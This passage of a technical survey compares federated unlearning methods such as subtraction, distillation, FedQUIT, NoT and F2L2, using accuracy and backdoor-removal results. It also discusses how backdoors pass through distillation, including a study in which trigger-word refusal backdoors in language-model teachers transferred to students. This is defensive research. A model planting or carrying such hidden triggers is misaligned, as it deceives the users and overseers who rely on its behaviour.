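| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.9 / 98.9 | 84.1 / 96.2 | 78.8 / 86.9 | 99.7 / 96.0 |
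| Further training by the other clients | 99.2 / 77.2 | 84.2 / 94.3 | 78.2 / 76.0 | 99.7 / 86.5 |
| Subtraction, then training by the other clients | 99.1 / 0.4 | 84.3 / 0.6 | 79.3 / 4.5 | 99.5 / 0.0 |
| Subtraction, then distillation | 98.7 / 0.3 | 84.8 / 2.2 | 79.4 / 4.4 | 99.2 / 0.0 |
| Distillation into a new random model | 98.7 / 0.5 | 78.6 / 1.7 | 68.4 / 14.7 | 98.3 / 7.5 |
| Retrained model | 98.7 / 0.3 | 84.3 / 3.8 | 77.8 / 4.9 | 99.6 / 0.0 |

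Further training alone left most of the backdoor in place, so it can't explain why a model passes this test. But distilling the old model into a new, randomly initialized one also removed most of the backdoor, without using any record of clients' updates. The subtracted model is still a better starting point than a random one, especially for MobileNet, where it ended 11 points more accurate.

Another of their experiments raises more doubt about what the test measures. Four attackers each planted a different backdoor in an MNIST model, and the server subtracted the updates of only one. The other three backdoors survived the subtraction, as they should have, but distillation then weakened them sharply. A low attack rate after distillation therefore cannot show that the server removed a particular client's contribution.

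### Can the teacher pass the knowledge back?

The teacher in this method is still influenced by the departed client's updates. Wu and colleagues argue that distillation will not pass a backdoor to the student, because a backdoor becomes active only when its trigger is present. The proxy data contain no triggers, so the teacher behaves like a clean model on them. Wu and colleagues also extend the argument to privacy, claiming that the student will not learn the client's private information as long as the server doesn't distil on the client's own data.

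They tested how clean the proxy data must be by adding images with the trigger to the MNIST proxy set. The student stayed free of the backdoor as long as fewer than 10 per cent of the images carried the trigger. Natural triggers are usually much rarer. One attack used cars with striped patterns, which appear in only 21 of about 6,000 CIFAR-10 car images.

The extension to privacy is much less convincing because, unlike a backdoor, most of what a model learns from a client affects its answers to ordinary inputs. Suppose a federation's model recognizes aircraft well mainly because one client had many photographs of them. If the proxy data include aircraft, the old model will label them well and the student will learn to do the same. Retraining without that client might have produced a model that often gets them wrong. Here distillation restores the influence that the server subtracted, and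 a backdoor test would not detect it.

Information about individual examples can also pass through a teacher to its student. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained teachers on one part of a dataset and students on a separate part that the teachers had labelled. They ran membership inference attacks to identify which examples the teachers had trained on. Distillation lowered the attacks' success on average, but many examples were nearly as easy to identify from the student as from the teacher.

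In one of their examples, an attack determined with 73 per cent accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using only the teacher's answers to ten other images. Two of the ten showed birds. Most of the rest had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher's answers for them slightly more bird-like. A student that learns from those answers also picks up this trace of the parrot. The leak was worse when the student's data contained near-duplicates of the private examples, and slightly worse at a higher temperature. Wu and colleagues' repair uses a high temperature and works best with proxy data that resemble the clients' data.

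Using very different proxy data can also pass backdoors from teacher to student. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested ten kinds of backdoor planted in CIFAR-10 teachers. None passed to the students when the proxy data were 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, which supports Wu and colleagues. But three methods that used artificial or unrelated images each passed on between three and eight of the ten, with attack success above 90 per cent.

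One of those methods used patches cut from a single large picture as proxy data. The patches contained no deliberate triggers, yet one backdoor worked on 100 per cent of marked images in the student, compared with 11 per cent after distillation on clean CIFAR-10 images. Hong and colleagues conclude that the poisoned teacher's answers alone can transfer a backdoor. Another method, like gated knowledge transfer, trains a generator to find images on which teacher and student disagree. Such a generator can find the trigger on its own, because teacher and student disagree on images that contain it.

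A server therefore has reason to use proxy data similar to the clients' data, to keep backdoors out, but not so similar that private examples leak. Neither study tested a student that began as a subtracted model, so the size of both effects in Wu and colleagues' method is unknown.

Recent work on language models weakens the argument further. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". They then trained students to match the teachers' output probabilities on ordinary instructions, with no examples of the backdoor. When the trigger was present, these students refused 19 to 85.5 per cent of requests, depending on the model. Students trained only on text written by the teachers refused 3 per cent or less. Wu and colleagues'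 repair matches probabilities, the riskier of the two methods.

Ordinary knowledge transferred even more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained another teacher on school science questions and had it generate sequences of numbers. Training a small student on those numbers alone raised its score on a science test from 50.0 to 56.3 per cent. With numbers from a teacher that had not been trained on the questions, the score fell to 47.4. Unrelated proxy data therefore may not keep a departed client's knowledge out of the student.

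If a federation's clients are still available, it can avoid the problem by having them repair the model. In the later paper by Wu and colleagues, subtraction followed by training on the other clients' data did as well on the backdoor test as subtraction followed by distillation. Training on the clients' data took longer, but it did not use the old model as a teacher. Not every client has to take part. Lang and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model with only 5 of their 25 clients, and its accuracy reached 67.0 per cent after ten rounds, compared with 69.5 per cent for the retrained model.

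### How much the server must store

A ResNet-18 update takes up about 45 MB, so ten hospitals that train for 200 rounds produce 2,000 updates, or about 90 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. A federation with 1,000 clients in each of 1,000 rounds produces a million updates, or about 45 TB. *FedCARE* (2026) objects that the storage needed grows with both the length of training and the number of participants.

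The two methods need different parts of that log. FedEraser uses the records of everyone except the departed client, and subtraction uses only the departed client's. Since nobody knows in advance who will leave, the server has to keep something for every client either way. But subtraction needs only the total of what each client sent, as Wu and colleagues point out in their later paper. The server can keep one running sum per client and discard the separate updates:

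| Federation | Every update | Every second round, for FedEraser | One sum per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals, 200 rounds | 90 GB | 45 GB | 0.45 GB |
| The same 1,000 clients in 1,000 rounds | 45 TB | 22.5 TB | 45 GB |
| 1,000 new clients in each of 1,000 rounds | 45 TB | 22.5 TB | 45 TB |

The running sum greatly reduces storage when the same clients return in every round, but not when each client takes part only once, as phones often do, because each sum is then a single update.

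Compression reduces the storage needed in both cases. Lang and colleagues calculate that training a small image network with 3.3 million parameters on 16 clients for 300 rounds produces about 127 GB of updates at eight bytes per number. Their scheme stores updates from a random selection of clients in each round, skips blocks of numbers that have barely changed since the last save, and rounds off the rest. It cut storage by a factor of about 32 with little further loss of accuracy. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that keeps only three things for each client: a summed update for the model's last layer and two other numbers. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that would be about 20 KB per client.

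FedEraser's log could be smaller still. Liu and colleagues store whole updates, but after the first round their formula uses only the updates' lengths. For the ten hospitals, these lengths are fewer than 2,000 numbers, or about 8 KB, and the clients could recalculate the first round's updates when needed. Each client could instead keep its own lengths and rescale its new updates before sending them. The server would then need only the weighted sum of the rescaled updates, which secure aggregation can provide. Liu and colleagues do not propose this, but it would let a federation run FedEraser without any per-client record on the server, as long as the remaining clients still had their data and were willing to train again.

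## Unlearning on the departing client's device: FedQUIT

Under FedEraser and subtraction, the departing client does nothing, although it is the only party that still has the forget set. If the client does the unlearning before it leaves, the server needs no per-client record and nobody has to share any data. The client can check that the shared model is getting worse on the client's own examples, but it can't see how much damage it is doing to the model's performance on everything else, because the other clients hold the retain set.

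### Raising the loss within a fixed distance

Training lowers the loss on a client's examples, so an obvious way to undo it is to raise that loss again. In the method of Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, the departing client does this by gradient ascent, which means stepping in the direction that increases the loss. The usual loss has no upper limit, and after enough such steps on a whole hospital's data the model would be little better than a random one. The client therefore keeps the parameters within a distance $\delta$ of a reference model. With $N$ clients of equal weight, the reference is

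$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(N\theta_T - \theta_T^k\right)$$

where $\theta_T$ is the shared model after the last round and $\theta_T^k$ is the local model that client $k$ sent in that round. This is the average of the models that the other clients sent. The departing client starts from it and takes one uphill step at a time. Whenever a step carries the parameters further than $\delta$ from the reference, the client moves them back to the nearest permitted point. It then sends the result to the server as the new shared model, and the remaining clients train that model for a few rounds to repair it.

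In the two-hospital example, suppose B, whose data have the value 6, leaves after two rounds. The shared model is at 3 and B's last local model was at 4, so the reference is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. B's loss grows as the parameter moves away from 6, so ascent pushes the parameter down from 2, and with a radius of $\delta$ = 1 it stops at 1. Retraining gives 1.5. One round of repair by hospital A happens to bring the model to 1.5 too, but further rounds take it towards 2, A's own value. The stopping point of the ascent depends entirely on the radius, which is unrelated to where retraining would end.

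The reference model retains some of B's influence. It leaves out what B sent in the last round, but the other clients' last models all started from a shared model that B had been influencing since the first round. The ascent and the repair have to remove the remaining influence. Halimi and colleagues set $\delta$ to a third of the distance between the reference and a random model, reasoning that the result should stay closer to the reference.

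The FedQUIT paper presents the method as storing no updates, but the formula uses the client's own last local model. The client therefore has to save that model and must have taken part in the last round. A hospital that joins every round can easily meet both conditions, but a phone that took part once, months ago, can't meet the second.

In most of their tests, Halimi and colleagues had the departing client plant a backdoor, as Wu and colleagues did. On MNIST, after ascent and one round of repair, the model classified 95.3 per cent of clean images correctly and the backdoor worked on 11.4 per cent of marked ones. Retraining took more than five rounds to match this. To reach 98.13 per cent accuracy with five clients, the method used 167 MB of communication and retraining used 453 MB, or about 6 and 17 rounds for a model of that size. This saving of 2.7 times is below the range of 5 to 24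 times that Halimi and colleagues report.

These tests suit the method because they make the departing client's data unlike anyone else's. In another test, the client's images were mirrored left to right. Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of this test because a retrained model still classified 71 per cent of mirrored images correctly, so there was little difference to detect. But hospitals that train a model together often have similar scans, and a departing hospital then has to remove its own influence without removing what the model learned from everyone's data.

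### Editing the shared model's answers

The two-teacher method handles this problem with retained examples, on which the student copies the original model. The departing client has none. It could drop that half of the loss and simply train its copy to match a random network on its own examples, but then nothing would hold the rest of the model in place. FedQUIT, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026, uses a single teacher instead. Its "virtual teacher" is the shared model with one of its answers changed:

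1. The client downloads the shared model and makes two copies, a fixed teacher and a student.
2. For each of its own examples, it computes the teacher's logits and replaces the one for the correct class with a low value.
3. It converts the edited logits into probabilities and trains the student to match them, usually for one epoch.
4. It sends the student to the server as the new shared model, and the remaining clients continue training from there.

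Suppose there are four classes, the first is correct, and the shared model's logits are 5, 2, 1 and 0. Replacing the 5 with the lowest of the four, 0, gives the virtual teacher in the table. The last two rows show what an incompetent teacher and RKLU, the distillation method that uses only the forget set, would ask for on the same example:

| Target | Correct class | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
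| Shared model, unedited | 0.930 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| FedQUIT's virtual teacher | 0.083 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| Incompetent teacher | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| RKLU | 0 | 0.356 | 0.327 | 0.316 |

In the first two rows, the second class is about 2.7 times as likely as the third, and the third 2.7 times as likely as the fourth. The other two targets flatten or erase these ratios, which changes training from the first step. The student's probabilities minus the virtual teacher's are 0.848, −0.564, −0.208 and −0.076, so the first step lowers the correct class's score and raises mainly the runner-up's. With an incompetent teacher, the differences are 0.680, −0.204, −0.233 and −0.244, so it raises the least plausible class's score the most.

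These ratios stand in for the missing retain set. If the shared model ranks "dog" above "fox" and "fox" above "lorry" for a photograph of a cat, it learned that ranking partly from other clients' images of dogs, foxes and lorries. To reproduce the ranking, the student has to keep some of the features behind it.

It's a partial substitute, though. The ranking constrains the student only on the client's own images, and low scores for ships on pictures of cats probably do little to preserve the model's ability to recognise ships. FedQUIT's developers measured the gap on a single machine, using the 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes from the two-teacher experiments. Training on the virtual teacher's answers for one class cut accuracy on the retained data from about 85 per cent to between 14 and 30 per cent. A random teacher used the same way left about 5 per cent, which is chance for 20 groups. One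 epoch on the retain set then brought FedQUIT back to about 85 per cent. The virtual teacher therefore preserves some of the model's accuracy, but much of the recovery depends on further training by the remaining clients.

The virtual teacher also misclassifies many of the client's images that a retrained model would get right, because it always ranks the correct class last or tied for last. Any close match with retraining therefore has to come from the whole procedure, including the repair rounds, in which training on similar images raises the scores of the correct classes again.

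### What a bound on the parameter change proves

One epoch of training can move the parameters only so far. With plain gradient descent, $S$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ and gradients no longer than $G$, the distance between the unlearned model and the shared one satisfies

$$\lVert\theta' - \theta_T\rVert \le \eta\, S\, G$$

With CIFAR-100 divided among ten clients, an epoch is 157 batches of 32 images. FedQUIT's experiments used Adam, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each parameter and rarely moves a parameter by much more than the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, each parameter can therefore change by at most roughly 0.016 in an epoch.

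A bound like this shows that the client can't completely ruin the model, but a client could satisfy it by returning the shared model unchanged, so it doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. A tight bound can even prevent the model from reaching the retrained one. After ten rounds in the two-hospital example, the shared model is at 4 and the retrained one at 2, so a procedure that can move the parameter by at most 0.5 will end at least 1.5 away from the retrained value. The radius $\delta$ in gradient ascent has the same limitation. Whether FedQUIT comes close to retraining has to be tested by experiment.

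### How close FedQUIT came to retraining

The main experiments divided CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 among ten clients and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 rounds. Each client in turn then left. In the "even" setting every client had a similar mix of classes, and in the "uneven" one each had many images of some classes and few or none of others. The repair continued until the model's test accuracy matched that of the retrained model. These are averages over the ten clients. Forget accuracy, in per cent, is accuracy on the departed client's training images:

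| Data | Measure | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Random teacher | FedQUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, even | Forget accuracy | 79.8 | 58.0 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 59.4 |
| | Rounds | – | 200 | 12.1 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | Forget accuracy | 62.9 | 33.5 | 37.4 | 48.4 | 34.6 |
| | Rounds | – | 200 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | Forget accuracy | 88.6 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 88.2 | 81.7 |
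| | Rounds | – | 200 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

The even setting is the harder test of unlearning. The original model scored 79.8 per cent on the client's training images but only 59.9 per cent on test images, so about 20 points came from having trained on those images. The retrained model scored 58 per cent on both. FedQUIT removed nearly all of the advantage, while gradient ascent, which had performed well on the backdoor test, left about two thirds of it. A membership inference attack gave a similar ranking. The attack classified 78 per cent of the client's images as training data in the original model, 56 per cent after retraining, 61 per cent after FedQUIT and 72 per cent after gradient ascent.

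With uneven data, the retrained model does much worse on the client's images, because the client may have held most of the examples of some classes. On CIFAR-100 with such data, FedQUIT's mean is only 1.1 points from the retrained model's, but the gap for individual clients averaged 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for even data. Gradient ascent's average gap was not much larger, at 4.3 points.

FedQUIT's repair needed 20 times fewer rounds than retraining with evenly distributed data and 54 times fewer with unevenly distributed data. When clients trained for ten local epochs per round, it needed 118 times fewer. These ratios compare the repair with a full 200 rounds of retraining, and would be smaller if retraining had levelled off sooner. The stopping rule is a bigger problem, because nobody in a real federation knows what accuracy a retrained model would reach. They have to guess when to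 stop, and forget accuracy may keep changing as the repair continues.

Quick repair can also be a bad sign. The random teacher needed the fewest rounds on uneven data, but its forget accuracy finished 15 points too high on CIFAR-100. It had probably disturbed the model's outputs without changing much inside the model, so a round or two of training restored everything, including what the client wanted removed.

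A wider comparison set FedQUIT against six other methods. With CIFAR-100 data spread evenly across clients, FedEraser finished at 59.5 per cent and FedQUIT at 59.4, while the other five methods finished between 69.0 and 74.7. On average across all settings, FedEraser came closer to retraining than FedQUIT, but it saved no communication and needs a per-client log. A federation of hospitals that has kept such a log, and whose members are willing to do the extra training, would get a better result from FedEraser.

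FedQUIT's advantage was smaller with a vision transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet and needed only 50 rounds on CIFAR-100. Its forget accuracy was 58.5 per cent, against 57.8 for retraining and 62.2 for gradient ascent, but its repair took 8.7 rounds and gradient ascent's took 6.9. Retraining took about 6 times as many rounds as FedQUIT. A short period of training on top of an existing model is quick to redo, so avoiding it saves less.

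A client could also leave without running FedQUIT. When one did so on uneven CIFAR-100 data and the other nine continued training, forget accuracy fell from 62.9 to 54.3 per cent after one round and to 45.4 per cent after twenty, still 12 points above the retrained model. FedQUIT came within a few points of the retrained model in about four rounds, so the work on the client's device has an effect beyond that of continued training alone.

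Whether the client edited the logits or the probabilities mattered more than the details of the edit. On evenly distributed data, setting the correct class's logit to zero gave a forget accuracy of 59.4 per cent, and setting it to the lowest of the other logits gave 59.7 per cent. Editing the probabilities gave 67 to 68 per cent.

### Forgotten classes that come back

In a federation, training usually continues after someone leaves, so forgetting has to survive it. FedQUIT's developers tested this on a single machine. They removed one class inside a CIFAR-100 group, either with FedQUIT or with the full two-teacher method, and then trained the model on the retain set, which contained no images of that class. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class, in per cent, after 0, 1 and 3 epochs of this further training:

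| Forgotten class | Retrained | Two teachers: 0, 1, 3 epochs | FedQUIT: 0, 1, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 3 | 5, 25, 24 | 24, 7, 9 |
| Lamp | 15 | 12, 49, 45 | 7, 18, 25 |
| Baby | 82 | 78, 82, 88 | 59, 80, 81 |
| Sea | 83 | 79, 91, 89 | 7, 86, 86 |

Right after unlearning, the two-teacher method is close to the retrained model in every row, as in its original paper. After one more epoch of training, with no pictures of rockets or lamps, it recognizes a quarter of the rockets and half of the lamps. A model that never learned about rockets recognizes only 3 per cent of them, so the knowledge must still have been in the parameters after unlearning. This fits the relearning experiments, in which a student that starts as the original model keeps abilities its outputs don't show.

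FedQUIT's student also starts as the original model. It did better here, but accuracy on lamps still rose to 28 per cent after two epochs, nearly twice the retrained model's figure. Before repair begins, FedQUIT leaves accuracy at 24 per cent on rockets and only 7 per cent on the sea, the reverse of what retraining would produce. These early figures mean little because the model is badly damaged in general at that stage.

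### Removing one class of a client's data

A client that stays in the federation may want to remove only part of its data. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called FedAF, designed mainly for a client that withdraws its examples of one class. Like FedQUIT, FedAF puts a teacher on the client's device, but an incompetent one. A component called the memory generator creates ten untrained networks, runs the images to be forgotten through each, and averages the outputs into a fake label for each image.

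Some untrained networks happen to favour particular classes. If their average output favoured the class being forgotten, the fake label would teach the model that class again. FedAF therefore multiplies that class's probability by a number between 0 and 1, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the ten networks' average is 0.30 for the class to be forgotten and 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 for three others. Halving the first and rescaling gives about 0.18, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.24.

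Li and colleagues deal with the missing retain set by making it costly to change important parameters. Let $M$ be the images with fake labels, $F$ the same images with their true labels, and $\theta^*$ the trained parameters. The client minimizes

$$L_M(\theta) - L_F(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \hat J(\theta-\theta^*)\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the model to predict the fake labels, and the second trains it not to predict the true ones. In the third, $\hat J$ is a compressed record of how strongly each parameter affects the loss on the client's data, so the penalty is larger for parameters that affect it more. This technique, called elastic weight consolidation, comes from research on training one network on several tasks in turn. Since the client can measure importance only on its own examples, the penalty protects what the model learned from other clients only where that knowledge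 depends on the same parameters.

With four clients, the penalty greatly improved test accuracy after unlearning. Li and colleagues put a backdoor in the images to be removed. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it worked 74 per cent of the time before unlearning. FedAF reduced that to 1.6 per cent, compared with 0.5 for retraining, and kept a test accuracy of 80.4 per cent, compared with 81.0. Without the penalty, FedAF removed the backdoor just as thoroughly, but test accuracy fell to 28 per cent. Removing one class took 9 seconds, compared with 891 for retraining. On MNIST, FedAF's test accuracy was about 4.5 points below the retrained model's.

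Li and colleagues treat zero accuracy on the removed data as ideal. That makes sense for backdoored images with wrong labels, but for ordinary images zero would be too low whenever other clients still have images of the same class.

The FedAF paper reports that the method needs the original images. It also reports that the method weakens as the federation grows, because the server averages the unlearned model with every other client's. With four equal clients, the unlearned model counts for a quarter of the result. FedQUIT and gradient ascent avoid this dilution because the departing client's model replaces the shared one.

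### What the departing client has to do

That replacement requires a lot of trust in the departing client. In an ordinary round among ten hospitals, one hospital's update has a weight of about a tenth, but a departing hospital replaces the whole model. A dishonest client could plant a backdoor that a test of accuracy on clean data would not reveal. It could also return the shared model unchanged and claim to have unlearned, and the server would struggle to tell because it has no forget set. Secure aggregation cannot hide an upload that the server receives alone, and that upload may reveal the examples the client wanted removed.

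For the same reason, these methods are no use against an attacker. A client expelled for poisoning the model has no motive to undo the damage. The methods suit a client that wants its influence removed and is willing to do the work, such as a person exercising the right to erasure on their own phone.

But FedQUIT works only if the phone still has the data it trained on. *NoT*, a paper on removing a client's contribution at the server by flipping the signs of some weights, objects that methods like these fail once the target data are gone. This is true of most phones today, since they seldom keep old examples for long and opting out can delete what is left. A federation that wanted on-device unlearning would have to ensure that the phone unlearns before it deletes the data. Even then, a phone that contributed in March and leaves in September may have only the summer's messages. Running FedQUIT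 on those would lower the model's confidence on text it never trained on, and leave the influence of the March text in place.

Song and colleagues object that a developer must delete the data first and correct the model afterwards. That objection is weaker here because the data are on the owner's device and the company running the federation never had them.

Hospitals meet the conditions more easily. A hospital that leaves after a quarrel may refuse to help, though the members could write the duty into their contract. A patient's request is harder to handle because the hospital isn't leaving. FedQUIT's loss is a sum over examples, so the hospital could apply it to one patient's scans, but the virtual teacher would then push the model away from diagnoses that a retrained model would usually still get right. The hospital would also be replacing everyone's model, and asking everyone to repair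 it, to remove the influence of a few images. Handling a month's requests together would mean fewer replacements and repairs, and would normally still meet the legal deadline.

This assumes that the remaining clients keep training. Halimi and colleagues try to keep the number of repair rounds low because, they observe, these clients have no incentive to help someone else unlearn. While a federation is still improving its model, the repair adds almost no work, because the clients would have run those rounds anyway. If training has already finished, the organisers have to call the clients back for perhaps ten more rounds. Until then, the server has to use either the damaged model that the departing client sent or the old one, which still reflects the data that client asked to have removed.

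## Removal at the server without per-client records

FedEraser and subtraction need a per-client log, and FedQUIT needs the departing client's device. None of them can be used if, for example, a phone's owner asks for erasure months after training, when the phone no longer has the examples and the server has kept only the shared model. Some alternatives remove the client's influence through further training on the remaining clients. Others change the original training so that removal is easier or rarely necessary. Several of these methods have names like "on-server" or "client-free" but still need gradients or other statistics from each client, sometimes including the one that has left.

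### Flipping the signs of a layer

The method in *NoT* needs no records at all. The server multiplies every weight in one layer, usually the first, by −1:

$$\theta'_\ell = \begin{cases} -\theta_\ell & \text{if layer } \ell \text{ is chosen} \\ \theta_\ell & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The remaining clients then train this damaged model until it works again. The damage is severe because units in many networks pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. A unit with weight 2 and input 3 used to pass on 6, but after the flip it computes −6 and passes on zero. The later layers therefore get inputs unlike any they were trained on.

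The damage is meant to speed up forgetting. If the remaining clients only continue training, the model barely changes, because it already fits their data and its gradients are small. This wouldn't matter in the two-hospital example, where hospital A's training brings the parameter to 2 from any starting value. In a deep network, however, many different sets of parameters can fit the same data, and further training may settle near the old set, which still carries the departed client's influence. After a flip, the clients have to move the parameters a long way to repair the model.

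*NoT* supports this with a theorem about the loss gap $\delta$, the difference between the model's loss on the retain set and its loss on the forget set. Leaving out the randomness of training, the time $t$ needed to change the gap satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{(\delta_t-\delta_0)^2}{L^2\,\lvert \mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}_t\rvert}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ and $\mathcal{L}_t$ are the losses on the retain set at the start and at time $t$, and $L$ limits how fast the gap can change as the parameters move. With $L = 1$, changing the gap by 0.5 takes at least 25 units of time if the retained loss falls by 0.01, but the minimum is only 0.125 if it falls by 2. So forgetting can't be quick unless the loss has far to fall. The theorem does not prove that a large fall in the loss causes forgetting, so the method has no guarantee.

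One objection is that the server produces the same damaged model whether hospital A or hospital B asks for removal, and the requests differ only in who does the repair. Full retraining also starts from the same random parameters whoever leaves, but those parameters contain no information about anyone. The flipped model still contains all the information in the original, since a second flip would restore it. With some activation functions, such as tanh, training could also restore the original by reversing the signs of the next layer's incoming weights. All the forgetting therefore has to happen during the repair, and only experiments can show whether it does.

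In the main experiments, one of ten clients with similar data left. The table gives accuracy on that client's data, in per cent, and the amount of communication *NoT* needed as a share of what retraining needed:

| Data and network | Retrained | Further training only | *NoT* | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, vision transformer | 48.3 | 94.2 | 50.8 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.7 | 97.4 | 91.6 | 44% |
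| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.0 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 53.3 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 96% |

The result in the first row is impressive because further training alone left almost all of the memorized examples in place. But on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the flip closed only a little over half of the gap between further training and retraining, and a membership attack still scored 55 per cent, compared with 50 for the retrained model. With the small network, the method saved little compared with retraining from scratch.

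In tests on the transformer, the flip worked better than further training alone, but replacing the same layer with random values or adding noise to it did not. This is probably because training can relearn a randomized layer to suit the untouched layers after it, whereas the easiest way to repair a flip is to change those later layers.

Another group, Nguyen, Hansaja and colleagues (2026), reported less favourable results for *NoT* in *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation*. They divided 20 clients among photographs, art, sketches and cartoons, then removed all the clients with one kind of image. Accuracy on the removed images was 73.2 per cent with *NoT*, close to the 70.5 per cent after retraining, but a membership attack scored 59.1 with *NoT* and 50.0 after retraining.

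*NoT* is compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the repair updates. It can also handle a request from a single patient, whose hospital stays in the federation and takes part in the repair without that patient's scans. When every client removed a random tenth of its Caltech-101 images, accuracy on those images fell to 50.3 per cent, compared with 47.6 after retraining. The repair used about half as much communication as retraining. It needs that much even when the request covers only one photograph, so here too a federation would have to handle many requests together.

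### "Server-side" methods that need the departing client

A more selective approach is to reset only the parameters that depend most on the forgotten data. In the method that Balordi and colleagues propose, each client measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of each parameter, once on the examples to forget and once on those to keep. From these measurements, the server gives parameter $i$ the score

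$$\left(\frac{h_i^{F}}{h_i}\right)^2$$

where $h_i^F$ is the curvature on the forget set and $h_i$ the curvature on all the data. If these are 4 and 5, the score is 0.64, and if they are 1 and 5, it is 0.04. In each layer, the server returns the highest-scoring parameters to their values from before training.

The server never sees a training example or an old update, but every client, including the departing one, sends it a curvature value for each parameter. Secure aggregation could hide most of these values, but when a whole client leaves, it can't hide that client's, because the forget-set curvature comes from that client alone. If the client has already left, the server has this curvature only if the client sent it at the end of training, which means the server has kept a per-client record.

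The results also depend on how much the clients' data differ. When each of five clients had one CIFAR-10 class to itself, resetting about 4 per cent of the parameters cut accuracy on the departed client's data from 69 to 11 per cent, compared with 0 for the retrained model. Test accuracy was 60 per cent, compared with 73 after retraining. When the clients had similar data, test accuracy fell to 49 per cent, compared with 78 after retraining.

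Balordi and colleagues also tried resetting the same number of parameters at random. After one epoch of training the reset parameters, this worked almost as well as choosing them by curvature score. If that holds more widely, the federation could skip the curvature statistics and rely on the repair training, as *NoT* does.

FOUL, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, stands for "federated on-server unlearning". During the original training, it splits part of the network in two. One part learns features that identify a class in any kind of image, and the other learns features specific to one kind, such as the style of a sketch. To remove a client, the server changes only the second part, combining the clients' updates so that the result agrees with those of the remaining clients and conflicts with those of the departing one:

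$$g = g_{\text{avg}} + \kappa\,\lVert g_{\text{avg}}\rVert\,\frac{g_R-g_F}{\lVert g_R-g_F\rVert}$$

Here $g_{\text{avg}}$ is the average update, $g_R$ and $g_F$ are weighted sums of the remaining and departing clients' updates, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. If $g_R$ is (3, 1), $g_F$ is (1, 3) and their average is (2, 2), then $\kappa = 0.5$ gives (3, 1), which equals $g_R$.

In FOUL, the server only combines the clients' uploads. In every round of unlearning, the departing clients must train on the data they want removed and upload the result, so the method cannot help with the phone that has lost its March data. The server also needs access to these uploads separately from the others. FOUL closely matched retraining on the four kinds of image, with 71.0 per cent accuracy on the removed data and an attack score of 51.9. It reached its best result in fewer than 50 rounds, compared with 75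 for retraining.

*ToFU* (Tran, Nguyen-Le and Pham, 2025) is designed to make the model memorize less from the start. Before each training step, the client crops, masks or otherwise alters its images, making the most alterations to those with the lowest loss. In a batch of four with losses of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and a maximum of four alterations, the images get 3, 2, 1 and 0. An added penalty encourages the model to respond to the altered image as it does to the original. When a client later wants some examples removed, it fine-tunes the model on the rest of its own data.

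The server needs no extra information, but the client has to stay and must have other data to train on. The theorem also only loosely supports the method, because it concerns transformations of the model's parameters, while the method transforms images. On CIFAR-100, ToFU had a test accuracy of 50 per cent and the retrained model only 46. On a set of face photographs the figures were 89 and 51, although ordinary federated training on those photographs reached 85. Removing some of the data should not lower a retrained model's accuracy by 34 points, so the retrained models had probably not finished training. ToFU may still be useful as preparation for other methods, since it raised FedEraser's combined score for accuracy and resistance to attack by about 6 per cent.

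### A linear model and one correction

With a simple enough model, the server can calculate the removal directly. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, get such a model by starting from a network that is already trained on other data, with parameters $w_0$, and replacing it with a straight-line approximation:

$$\tilde f(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

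The clients train $w$ by federated averaging with a squared-error loss. Because the output is now linear in $w$, the loss is a single bowl with the same curvature everywhere, and one Newton step goes straight to the bottom. This is the kind of step that Basaran and colleagues used with surrogate data. To remove a client, the server computes

$$\hat w = w^* - H_p^{-1}\,\nabla L(w^*; R)$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained parameters, $\nabla L(w^*; R)$ for the remaining clients' average gradient and $H_p$ for the curvature.

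In the two-hospital example, long training brings the shared parameter to 4. Hospital A's gradient there is 4 − 2 = 2 and the curvature is 1, so removing B moves the parameter to 4 − 2/1 = 2, the retrained value. If the server wrongly estimated the curvature as 2, the parameter would move only to 4 − 2/2 = 3.

The method, called F2L2, needs no old models and no help from clients after the request, but it needs two things that an ordinary server lacks. The first is each client's gradient from the end of training. These gradients need as much space as one running sum per client, and secure aggregation would normally hide them. If the remaining clients were still available, the server could instead ask them for the sum of their gradients at the final model, which would take one secure round.

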